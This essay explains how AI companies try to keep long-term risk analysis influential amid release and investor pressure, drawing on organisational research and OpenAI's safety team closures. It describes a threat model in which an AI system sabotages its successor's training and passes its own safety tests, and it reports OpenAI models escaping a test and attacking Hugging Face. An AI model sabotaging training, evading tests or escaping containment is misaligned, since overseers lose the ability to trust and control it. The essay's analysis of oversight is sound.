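# How AI developers keep long-term risk analysis influential when there is pressure to release

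## What is long-term risk analysis in an AI company, and what does it compete with?

Long-term risk analysis is an AI company's study of the dangers it expects from later models, or over several years, beyond the tests required for the next release. These companies also sell access to their models, compete for the same customers and release new models every few weeks. Under this pressure, a company can still train and launch models exactly as it would have without the analysis, even when the analysis is careful, early and correct. Whether that happens depends a good deal on which teams, offices, rules and routines give the analysis influence over decisions during a launch.

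### The basic terms

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A *release* makes a model available to people outside the company. They may use it through the company's app, connect their own software to it through a paid service (an API), or download its weights, the numbers that training produces. The developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Developers also use models internally before any release, and some of the dangers start there.

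A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version). Its core is a table of *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards, and the safeguards Anthropic plans for each. At the lower of two thresholds for weapons, a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. At the higher one, a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

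Long-horizon analysts study models that nobody has trained yet, and they write for the colleagues who will decide whether and how to train them. Three other kinds of work are closely related. Pre-release testers have a launch date and must judge whether a finished model, with the safeguards that exist that week, may be released. Product safety staff deal with harm that customers do or suffer now, such as scams, abuse and tricks for getting round the filters. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, often publish papers, which can be excellent science without bearing on any decision the company has to make. These jobs overlap, since one person may do all of them in a month, and analysts can use this spring's test scores to make forecasts about next spring.

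### A forecast, a threat model and a plan

At their most basic, the analysts forecast when the company's models will cross a given threshold, preferably as a range of dates. Anthropic, for example, will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. A dramatic acceleration means progress at both twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and twice the fastest rate it has seen, without such help, over at least three generations of models.

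The doubling applies to an exponent, so it squares a year's growth. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. Fitting two such years into one multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81, not by 18. To forecast the crossing, or even to recognise it, somebody needs a baseline recorded over several generations of models, which nobody can assemble in the two weeks before a launch.

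A *threat model* describes a specific way a model might do harm, and analysts can write one for a system that does not exist yet. Anthropic describes AI systems that staff rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, inside the company that builds their successors. Such a system might write code for the next training run and alter the run. It might also help run the safety tests on the resulting model, and those tests would show no problems. If that is possible, a clean test result is weak evidence of safety, and the company needs other sources of evidence (monitoring, code review, restrictions on access) in place before the system exists.

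The third product is a plan for safeguards that take a long time to build. For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans "moonshot" projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans central logs of all its critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. Suppose one such safeguard takes twelve months to build, and forecasters expect the threshold to be reached in the same time. The company then has to commit engineers today, against a danger that no current model poses. If the capability arrives four months sooner than forecast, the company must spend those four months either holding the model back or running it without the safeguard. If the engineers instead start four months too early, the company loses some money and the use of some engineers whom another team wanted. Starting early therefore looks worthwhile, but the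 loss is certain and immediate, and it falls on colleagues who have a launch to finish.

### Seven weeks at the top

Since early 2024, new releases have often changed which AI model is the most capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. The median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's was 98 days.

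At a median of seven weeks per lead, the lead changes three or four times during a six-month study and about seven times while a company builds a safeguard that takes a year. The mean is also about seven weeks (17 leads in roughly 850 days, or 50 days each), so the median isn't misleading because of a few long leads among many short ones.

Epoch AI's figure counts changes in the leading model, even when the same company made both models. OpenAI's o1-mini lost the lead to OpenAI's o1, and GPT-5 lost it to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, by 150.48 points to 150.00, although the margin of error on each score is several points. Epoch AI notes that several of the leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. The 17 changes are therefore a fair measure of how often the best available model improves, but they overstate how often one company overtakes another. The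 first measure may matter more to an analyst, because a study of what "the current models" can do goes out of date whichever company made the new one.

### The money

Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, a summary of the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Postponing a launch does not forfeit that much, since customers keep paying for the older models, but anyone who wants three more weeks for risk analysis has to ask for them at a company with revenue on that scale.

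The third-quarter figures also hint at how falling behind rivals affects revenue. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, while the same filings imply growth of about 140% in the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and mentions a possible seasonal dip. This is one reader's interpretation, and growth of 140% a quarter had to slow at some point. If it is right, though, a few months of weaker models slowed revenue growth almost immediately.

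Costs add to this pressure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that customers pay by use while many infrastructure costs are fixed, and that Anthropic has warned investors that slower growth could strain its liquidity. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so for now the pressure is to keep growing rather than to stay solvent.

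Long-term risk analysis also competes with pressure from the stock market. SpaceX, which builds AI models as well as rockets, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic passed that on November 19 with a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. OpenAI may be next. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* described it as rebuilding its leadership before an expected listing, in the hope of overtaking Anthropic among business customers. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot order a launch. But a listed company reports to investors every three months, which is half the length of the six-month study.

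Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that work on safeguards needs several parts of the company, sometimes at a sacrifice, and "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In its prospectus, the company also warns that, with AI now speeding up its research, progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This warning is limited evidence, because a risk factor comes with no estimate of how likely it is. Companies going public also commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. There is less testimony from staff. The State of AI, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic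 in 2026, called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

Commercial interests both compete with long-term risk analysis and support it. Revenue pays the analysts' salaries, and The State of AI argues that open talk of existential risk has served Anthropic as marketing. A reputation for caution attracts customers and recruits. But a company can earn that reputation by employing analysts and publishing their work, whether or not anyone acts on it, so the analysts' influence on decisions has to be tested separately.

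### When does analysis have influence?

Analysis has influence if a decision on training, release, staffing or money would have been different without it.

Long-term risk analysis has influence only if it changes what the company does. Suppose analysts warn in March that the next model will probably cross a weapons threshold, and the company launches it in June. If the company would have launched the same model on the same day with the same safeguards without the warning, the warning had no influence, even if many executives read it. A forecast can also have influence without delaying a launch. The company might launch on the planned day with a filter that engineers began building a year earlier because of a forecast. Outsiders would see no delay, but the forecast changed what engineers worked on that year. Influence doesn't show that the analysis was good, since a mistaken forecast can change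 a decision as easily as a sound one.

Testing for influence by asking whether a decision would have been different without a warning gives the wrong answer when two teams each send a warning that would have been enough to postpone a launch. The launch would still be postponed if either warning were removed, so the test finds that neither had influence. The sensible remedy is to imagine removing both. Influence can also be hard to see because an engineer who expects the risk team to object may never propose a risky design. The team has influence in that case, since the design would have been different without it, but no document records it.

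### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can seldom apply this test. Even people involved in a decision have to guess what the company would otherwise have done, and outsiders usually haven't seen the analysis either. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports but may redact passages for legal, commercial, public-safety or privacy reasons, and promises the full text to at least 200 employees. The criteria are also loose, so even a reader who had every test score could not tell whether management had followed its analysts or overruled them. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and according to NDTV Profit, it told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release.

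The remaining evidence is indirect, and each piece has more than one possible explanation. The most visible sign is a delayed launch, but a company may also delay because the model disappoints or computing power runs short, and it would still have good reason to mention safety. A delay is therefore stronger evidence when the company names the finding behind it and the condition for going ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure. thezvi finds the prospectus much less forthcoming. In that reading, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow down alone. Neither the promise nor the prospectus is itself a decision,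 as moving a launch date because of a finding would be.

Budgets are better evidence of a company's priorities than statements, because money and computing power spent on a distant risk can't be spent on the next model. But budgets are harder to see, and a large safety budget may go mostly to testing the next release. Outsiders can more easily track whether teams survive, through departures and reorganisations. Axios, for example, mentions a reorganisation under way at OpenAI in August 2026, along with the exits of its heads of safety and ethics. But a team can survive for years without changing a decision, and a company can dissolve a team and move its members closer to decision-makers.

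The last sign is a published override, a record that leaders went ahead against the advice of their own analysts. The advice did not change that decision, but it reached the people who made it, and they had to give a reason for rejecting it.

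## Why does urgent work crowd out long-term analysis?

Leaders may have no long-term analysis to consider, because the person who was going to do it spent the month on a launch. Research on organisations offers four explanations for this. They come from studies of offices, factories and listed companies, not AI developers, so each needs some adapting to apply here.

### Deadlines and feedback

James March and Herbert Simon gave the oldest explanation in *Organizations* (1958), an influential book on how companies make decisions. They argued that routine work drives out planning, and expected a person with both kinds of work to turn first to the tasks that have a known procedure. They called this a "Gresham's law" of planning, after the rule that bad money drives out good because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. In a later passage, which Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure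 of Organizational Planning* reproduces, Simon added that crises also drive out planning, and that managers never have enough time and attention for every contingency.

An engineer at an AI company might have two tasks on Monday. One is to rerun a failed test before Thursday's launch meeting. The other is to work out how the company would notice a model sabotaging the training of its successor. The test has a procedure, a colleague waiting for the result and an obvious end, and the study has none of these. Each time the engineer postpones the study for a week, the delay does almost no harm and is reasonable, but twenty-six such delays add up to half a year. When the most capable model changes about every seven weeks, there will usually be another test to rerun.

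Levinthal and March (1993) argue in *The Myopia of Learning* that learning from experience tends to make organisations neglect long-term work even more. They distinguish *exploitation*, using and refining what an organisation already knows, from *exploration*, the search for new knowledge. Exploitation produces clearer and earlier feedback than exploration. A team that speeds up its launch process sees the benefit at the next launch. As it gets better at launching, it gives up more by spending an hour on anything else. Levinthal and March call this the success trap, and they expect it to be worse where decision-makers change jobs quickly, since a manager who will be gone in a year has little reason to wait three years for results.

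Rare dangers are especially hard to learn about. If each launch carried a 2% chance of a serious accident, a company would still have about an 82% chance of getting through ten launches without one (0.98^10), and its record would then look the same as that of a company taking no risk. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety, where most staff never see a major accident and so come to overestimate their ability to prevent one. Organisations then promote people with good records, some of whom were skilful and some lucky, and both groups reach senior posts expecting things to go well.

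Competent junior staff can also hide a long-term problem by adjusting to each difficulty as it comes, which relieves the pressure on their superiors to change the policy. If engineers patch a safety filter before every launch, executives have less reason to ask whether that sort of filter will work at all on the model after next.

Timing also works against long-term analysis. Levinthal and March write that "by the time knowledge is needed, it is too late to gain it", but before then nobody can say exactly which knowledge the company will need. This makes it harder for an analyst to justify spending six months studying a danger that may never arise, while the launch team can say exactly what it needs and by what date.

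March and Simon were only making a prediction, and *The Myopia of Learning* is a theoretical essay built on other people's studies. Neither measures how much planning companies lose. Levinthal and March also describe the reverse problem, a failure trap, in which an organisation drops each new idea before it has learned to use it and rushes on to another. They think the right balance between exploration and exploitation is hard to specify, so their theory can't show that a given company does too little long-term analysis.

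AI developers also explore a great deal. Training a new kind of model is exploration, but benchmark scores arrive soon after the training ends. The theory predicts a shortage of work with slow and unclear feedback, rather than of exploration in general. Long-term risk analysis is close to the extreme case, since a forecast about 2029 can't be checked until 2029.

### Rewards for the work that shows

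Even if the engineer finds time for both tasks, the company may reward one more than the other. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them well. Rewarding one task makes people work harder on it, but it also draws their attention away from the others. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to put more effort into what the test covers and less into curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

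A small calculation shows how complete the shift can be. An employee divides effort between release work, *a*, and long-term analysis, *b*. Effort becomes more tiring the more of it there is, and only the total matters, so its cost to the employee is (*a* + *b*)²/2. The company rewards release work at 6 per unit and analysis at 2 per unit, whether in pay, promotion or praise. The employee chooses *a* and *b* to make this as large as possible:

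6*a* + 2*b* − (*a* + *b*)²/2

A little more effort adds *a* + *b* per unit to the employee's burden, whichever task it goes to. Release work earns 6 per unit and analysis only 2, so the employee puts all their effort into release work and stops when the added burden reaches 6 per unit. They do 6 units of release work and no analysis, for a net reward of 36 − 18 = 18. Moving one unit to analysis would reduce the reward by 4 and leave the employee just as tired.

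In this example, the company rewards analysis but still gets none. Raising that reward from 2 to 5 would change nothing, because the reward for release work would still be higher.

Now the company hires an analyst who does only analysis, at the same 2 per unit and with an effort cost of *b*²/2. The analyst maximises 2*b* − *b*²/2 and stops at 2 units, beyond which more effort would cost more than it earns. The company now gets 6 units of release work and 2 of analysis without raising the reward for analysis. This works because the analyst's only alternative to analysis is rest, while the first employee could do release work that paid three times as much.

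With only one employee, the company could cut the reward for release work to 2. The employee would then be indifferent between the tasks and might agree to divide the time as asked, but would do only 2 units of work in total. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it.

If an employer can't measure a task at all, it can only protect that task by weakening the rewards for other work. In one economic model, a job has an essential part that nobody can measure, and people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive. The best contract then pays a fixed wage, because a bonus for the measurable part would draw all the effort there. Long-term analysis is close to this case, since a manager can count an analyst's reports but can hardly tell this year whether they were right.

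Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able people. Each task should be one person's responsibility, with one person taking the tasks that are hardest to measure, under weaker incentives, and the other taking the easiest to measure, under stronger ones. In theory, this supports having a separate long-term risk team, however such teams have fared in practice.

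The field evidence they cite fits the theory but doesn't test this part of it, because it doesn't compare one mixed job with two separate ones. Firms in the electronic components industry tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives when they found it hard to measure what each salesperson sold. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Both findings suggest that measurement affects how companies pay and organise people.

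Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that they exaggerate an employer's freedom to separate tasks. A factory can't always make one worker responsible for speed and another for quality. Similarly, a risk analyst may need to work on training runs to understand what could go wrong with them. Most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also treats effort on one task as a pure substitute for effort on another. If a morning of release work makes the afternoon's risk analysis easier, the case for separate jobs is weaker.

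For an AI company, the model's larger omission is whether anyone uses the analysis. In the model, the analyst's effort benefits the employer directly, but in a company a colleague usually has to act on the analysis first. Suppose that acting on it takes one unit of the release employee's effort and earns no reward. An employee who does so would do 5 units of release work and 1 unit of follow-up, for a net reward of 30 − 18 = 12, compared with 18 for ignoring the report. The employee therefore gains 6 by ignoring it. Hiring the analyst has raised the amount of analysis from 0 to 2, but that analysis may still have no influence unless the company rewards or requires the follow-up.

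Putting long-term analysis in a separate department may even make colleagues less likely to want it. Levinthal and March point out that companies judge departments separately and ignore their effects on one another. Separate departments also hear less about each other's work and gradually come to think it less relevant.

### Prevention that nobody notices

Neglect can also lead to more neglect. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) start by defining a factory's output as the hours people work multiplied by what they produce per hour, which they call *capability*. Capability grows slowly with maintenance, training and better procedures, and declines slowly without them. Much of the trouble comes from that delay.

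The loop starts when output falls short of a target. Managers can invest in capability, which makes every later hour more productive, but the benefit may take months to appear in a simple process and years in a complex one such as product development. They can instead press people to work harder, which raises output right away. People first give up breaks, then evenings. When they have no more hours to add, they cut the time they spend on maintenance and training.

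Output rises again at first because the machines haven't yet had time to deteriorate. Then capability falls, which lowers output and reopens the gap. Managers press harder, and people cut prevention further. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*. Better capability can also close the gap and free time for more improvement, but in most of the organisations they studied, capability declined.

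An invented example shows why cutting prevention looks like a success. A team spends 30 hours a week on production and 10 on prevention, and makes one unit per production hour, so it produces 30 units a week. It then moves all 10 prevention hours into production, and weekly output rises to 40. If capability then falls by 5% a month, weekly output is still 34 after three months and 31 after five, and it drops below the original 30 only in the sixth month. By then the manager has reported five months of higher output and may have moved to another job.

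Managers also misread why output rose. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager applies pressure and gets the equivalent of six extra productive hours per person per week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web-surfing, and four come from quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager can't see this, credits the pressure with all six hours and concludes that the staff had been slacking. The next time output falls, more pressure seems the obvious answer. Staff reinforce the mistake by hiding their shortcuts, and engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

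The article takes its title from a car company engineer's complaint about who gets credit. Even good managers would struggle to give credit for prevention. If a safeguard cuts the chance of an accident in a given year from 10% to 5%, the most likely outcome with or without it is no accident, so nobody can point to one that it prevented. But many people notice when a colleague rescues a failing project at the last minute. Repenning and Sterman found that companies promoted such rescuers, who then tended to favor people like themselves.

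This evidence is detailed but fairly narrow. Repenning and Sterman drew on more than a dozen detailed case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, but the theory first emerged from two improvement programmes at one carmaker. Their graphs of output rising and then falling are simulations of a hypothetical process. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors* describes an inductive study of a single firm, which built the theory from that case and did not test it on new ones. *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper, extends the idea to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minnesota and to American health care. Neglected maintenance is likely to be found where a bridge has collapsed, so the bridge example can't show how often neglect leads to collapse.

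The trap should apply well to AI developers in one respect, because the long-term analysts' tools, such as threat models and baselines, take time to build and go out of date. Repenning and Sterman expect improvements to wear out faster where products and staff change quickly, and few industries change their products or staff faster than AI.

A factory's managers eventually notice neglected machines because output falls, but an AI company that neglects long-term analysis may keep launching models on time for years. The neglect would slow launches only if something in the launch process depended on the analysis, such as a required test that nobody had built. Otherwise the neglect may lead to an accident, perhaps just one, and the harm may fall mostly on people outside the company.

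### Meeting the quarter's target

Managers in the capability trap do damage without noticing, whereas the financial executives surveyed in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005) mostly knew what they were giving up. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal used a questionnaire and in-depth interviews to ask, among other things, what a company would do if it were about to miss its quarterly earnings target. Most respondents would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance. Many would also delay a new project, even if that sacrificed some long-term value.

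Accounting rules make it tempting to cut long-term research. A company generally has to record research spending as an expense immediately, while any benefit comes later. Cancelling a $10 million study therefore adds $10 million to this quarter's pre-tax profit, even if the study would have saved $15 million three years later. Investors see the profit but don't know about the study. If the company misses its profit target, they may suspect deeper trouble and sell their shares, so even an executive who thinks the target is meaningless has a reason to hit it.

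Telling a factory supervisor what skipped maintenance will cost might break the capability trap, but it would do little to sway an executive who has already weighed that cost and chosen better results this quarter.

The survey is weaker evidence about AI safety than about corporate finance. Respondents described what they would do, which may differ from what they have done, and financial executives seldom decide whether a model is safe to launch. "Long-term value" in the survey also means value to the company, so an executive who cared as much about profits in 2040 as about profits this quarter could still neglect a danger that would fall mainly on other people. And investors in fast-growing AI companies probably care more about growth than about steady earnings, so managers may fear missing a launch date or a revenue target instead.

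This account also has to explain why so few companies suffer disasters if so many executives would sacrifice the long term. *Making the Numbers?*, a later paper, calls this "the Puzzle of Only Occasional Disaster" in its subtitle. One explanation is that some of the projects executives cut were presumably bad ones. The capability trap also suggests that the same cut does very different amounts of damage depending on how much slack a company has.

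If the team that stopped its prevention work changes its mind after two months, its capability will have fallen by about 10%, and putting the 10 hours back into prevention would leave output at 27. With a target of 25, the team can do this and repair the damage, but with a target of 30 it can't, and the decline continues. A company that skips one risk study during a launch may likewise lose very little if somebody returns to it in a quieter month, but when launches are a few weeks apart, that month may never come.

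## Do dedicated teams survive?

An AI company can keep launches from taking up all of its analysts' time by employing some analysts who don't work on launches. OpenAI has set up several teams roughly like this since 2023. It has closed most of them, and the status of one is disputed. One team's name includes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which means a single AI system as smart as any person.

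| OpenAI team | Began | Ended | Size | Mandate | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | About 25 | Find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people | Researchers should work within the wider research division |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | October 2024 | – | Prepare for AGI | – |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | 7 | Promote and explain the company's mission | Routine reorganisation |
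| Preparedness | 2023 | July 2026, according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies closing it | – | Assess catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and design safeguards | "Streamlining" |
| Safety Systems | By 2024 | Still running | – | Align models and test them for dangerous capabilities | Under a joint head of research and safety since July 2026, to integrate safety with model development |

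Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* describes what happened to the first four teams as a gradual dismantling of OpenAI's research on long-term risk. Mission Alignment doesn't really fit that description. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's job was to promote the company's aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, called it a support unit that explained this aim to employees and the public. OpenAI also said that the members moved to similar work elsewhere in the company, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI lost little or no risk analysis by closing the team.

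Safety Systems still exists, and it works closer to launches than Superalignment did. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who ran the team from 2024 until July 2026, oversaw model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. If a company closed such a team, it would need someone else to test its next model within weeks, whereas closing Superalignment delayed no launch. This fits March and Simon's prediction that routine work drives out planning, although one surviving team is weak evidence for it.

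All five teams belong to one company with one chief executive, so they are closer to a single observation than to five. Microsoft also broke up its Ethics and Society team in 2023, and Meta its Responsible AI team, but both worked mainly on harms from current products. Closures also get news coverage that a safety team still operating at Google DeepMind or Anthropic does not. A list of closures therefore can't show how long dedicated teams usually last, but it can show in some detail how a team loses its influence. Superalignment is the best-documented case.

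### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that AI systems much smarter than people might arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control them. The usual training methods rely on people to judge a model's output, which stops working once people can't tell good output from bad. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team, which gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

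They planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and have many copies of it work on aligning stronger systems. AI systems would first help people judge work that people found too hard to judge alone. The team would then automatically search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its methods caught them. The plan needed a lot of computing power, or *compute*, and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

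OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The announcement promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on, so the company could count work done outside the Superalignment team toward the promise.

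OpenAI also set no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the share. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That is far below what the first two readings require in the first year. On the third reading, the team was on schedule when OpenAI closed it, and the promise is almost impossible to break before July 2027.

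OpenAI allocated compute through a budget that it reviewed every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it got far less than 20% in the regular budget and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

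These sources were anonymous, and people who worked with a team may overestimate the resources it was due. They had some reason to stay anonymous, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. But their accounts of the refusals agree, Leike publicly described the same shortage, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, so it is reasonable to believe that the team got much less than a fifth.

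The sources disagree about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never resumed work at OpenAI. The team had lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team suffered because of its leader's part in a boardroom fight, and a similar team elsewhere might do better. If the other source is right, OpenAI never gave the work the priority it had announced, even while a cofounder was in charge.

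### Leike's resignation and the company's reply

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his explanation on X, where he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. More compute would not have resolved his other complaint, reported in Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, that the team had too little say over the company's work.

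The company told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Superalignment had lasted a little over ten months, less than a quarter of the time it had set itself.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. But they described a different approach, with much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work on making later ones safe. They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

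A serious argument for this is that a theory about a system nobody has built may be wrong, whereas researchers who test an existing model can correct a mistake this month. Superalignment's founders partly agreed, since they too had planned to experiment on current models. But the reply changed the purpose of the experiments. Superalignment was meant to have methods ready before the systems that needed them existed, and tests of the next release come too late for safeguards that take a long time to build. Levinthal and March's theory would predict this move towards work with quicker feedback.

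More people left over the following months, and Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had gone by August. A spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". In mid-2024, OpenAI also moved Aleksander Madry, the first head of Preparedness, to work on AI reasoning.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the argument for separate jobs, but the Superalignment case complicates it. The analyst in the model needs only effort, whereas Superalignment's members also needed chips that other teams wanted, and executives decided every quarter who would get them. A separate team protects its members' time, but it protects their equipment only if somebody has fixed how much they will get, when they will get it and who must deliver it.

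### The reorganisation of July 2026

Two years later, OpenAI moved the rest of its safety staff closer to research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who would take the new post of vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the memo and a statement Chen gave to *Wired*, whose reporting it drew on.

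In the memo, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened the time between releases, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. In the statement, he added that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". So his reason for the merger was release pressure. A safety team that has only a few weeks for questions, and has to go through another department for each one, may get its answers after the launch. But in the memo Chen took the pace of releases as given, and a safety department that reorganises to keep up with launches has less time to ask whether they are coming too fast.

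The second change is in dispute. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cyberattacks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing.

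OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. ETV Bharat received the same statement for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. Both describe specialists in charge of separate subjects, which Constantin notes isn't in dispute. The accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI could settle it by publishing whether they share a budget and staff, and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for combining their findings. Jain can see all three subjects, but she also runs the rest of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February 2026, no longer has the general role of head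 of Preparedness. According to Adnkronos, he now concentrates on AI systems that improve themselves.

That last detail makes the change harder to judge. Self-improving AI is about as long-term a subject as a developer can study, so Scandinaro may now have more time for long-term analysis than when he also had to oversee tests for the next release. OpenAI may have replaced a team that studied risks broadly with a specialist in one long-term risk.

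### Separate teams or embedded staff?

Tom's Guide describes the basic disagreement over separate safety teams in *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. If a safety team joins at the end of development, others have already made the important decisions, while safety staff who work beside the engineers can spot problems early. But a separate team can counterbalance people whose job is to make the model more capable. When OpenAI absorbed its Superalignment team into its research division in 2024, Holmes took the case for integration seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but also found good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

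Suppose a model needs a change to its training data. The change takes two weeks if engineers make it before training starts and ten if they have to retrain the model, and the company will accept a delay of at most four weeks. An analyst embedded in the training team, who is busy with other work, has a 30% chance of noticing the problem before training starts. A separate team with months to study it has a 90% chance of finding it, but reports after training. The company therefore has a 30% chance of making the change if it embeds the analyst, and no chance if it relies on the separate team. If it would accept a ten-week delay, the separate team would be the better choice, with a 90% chance of getting the change made.

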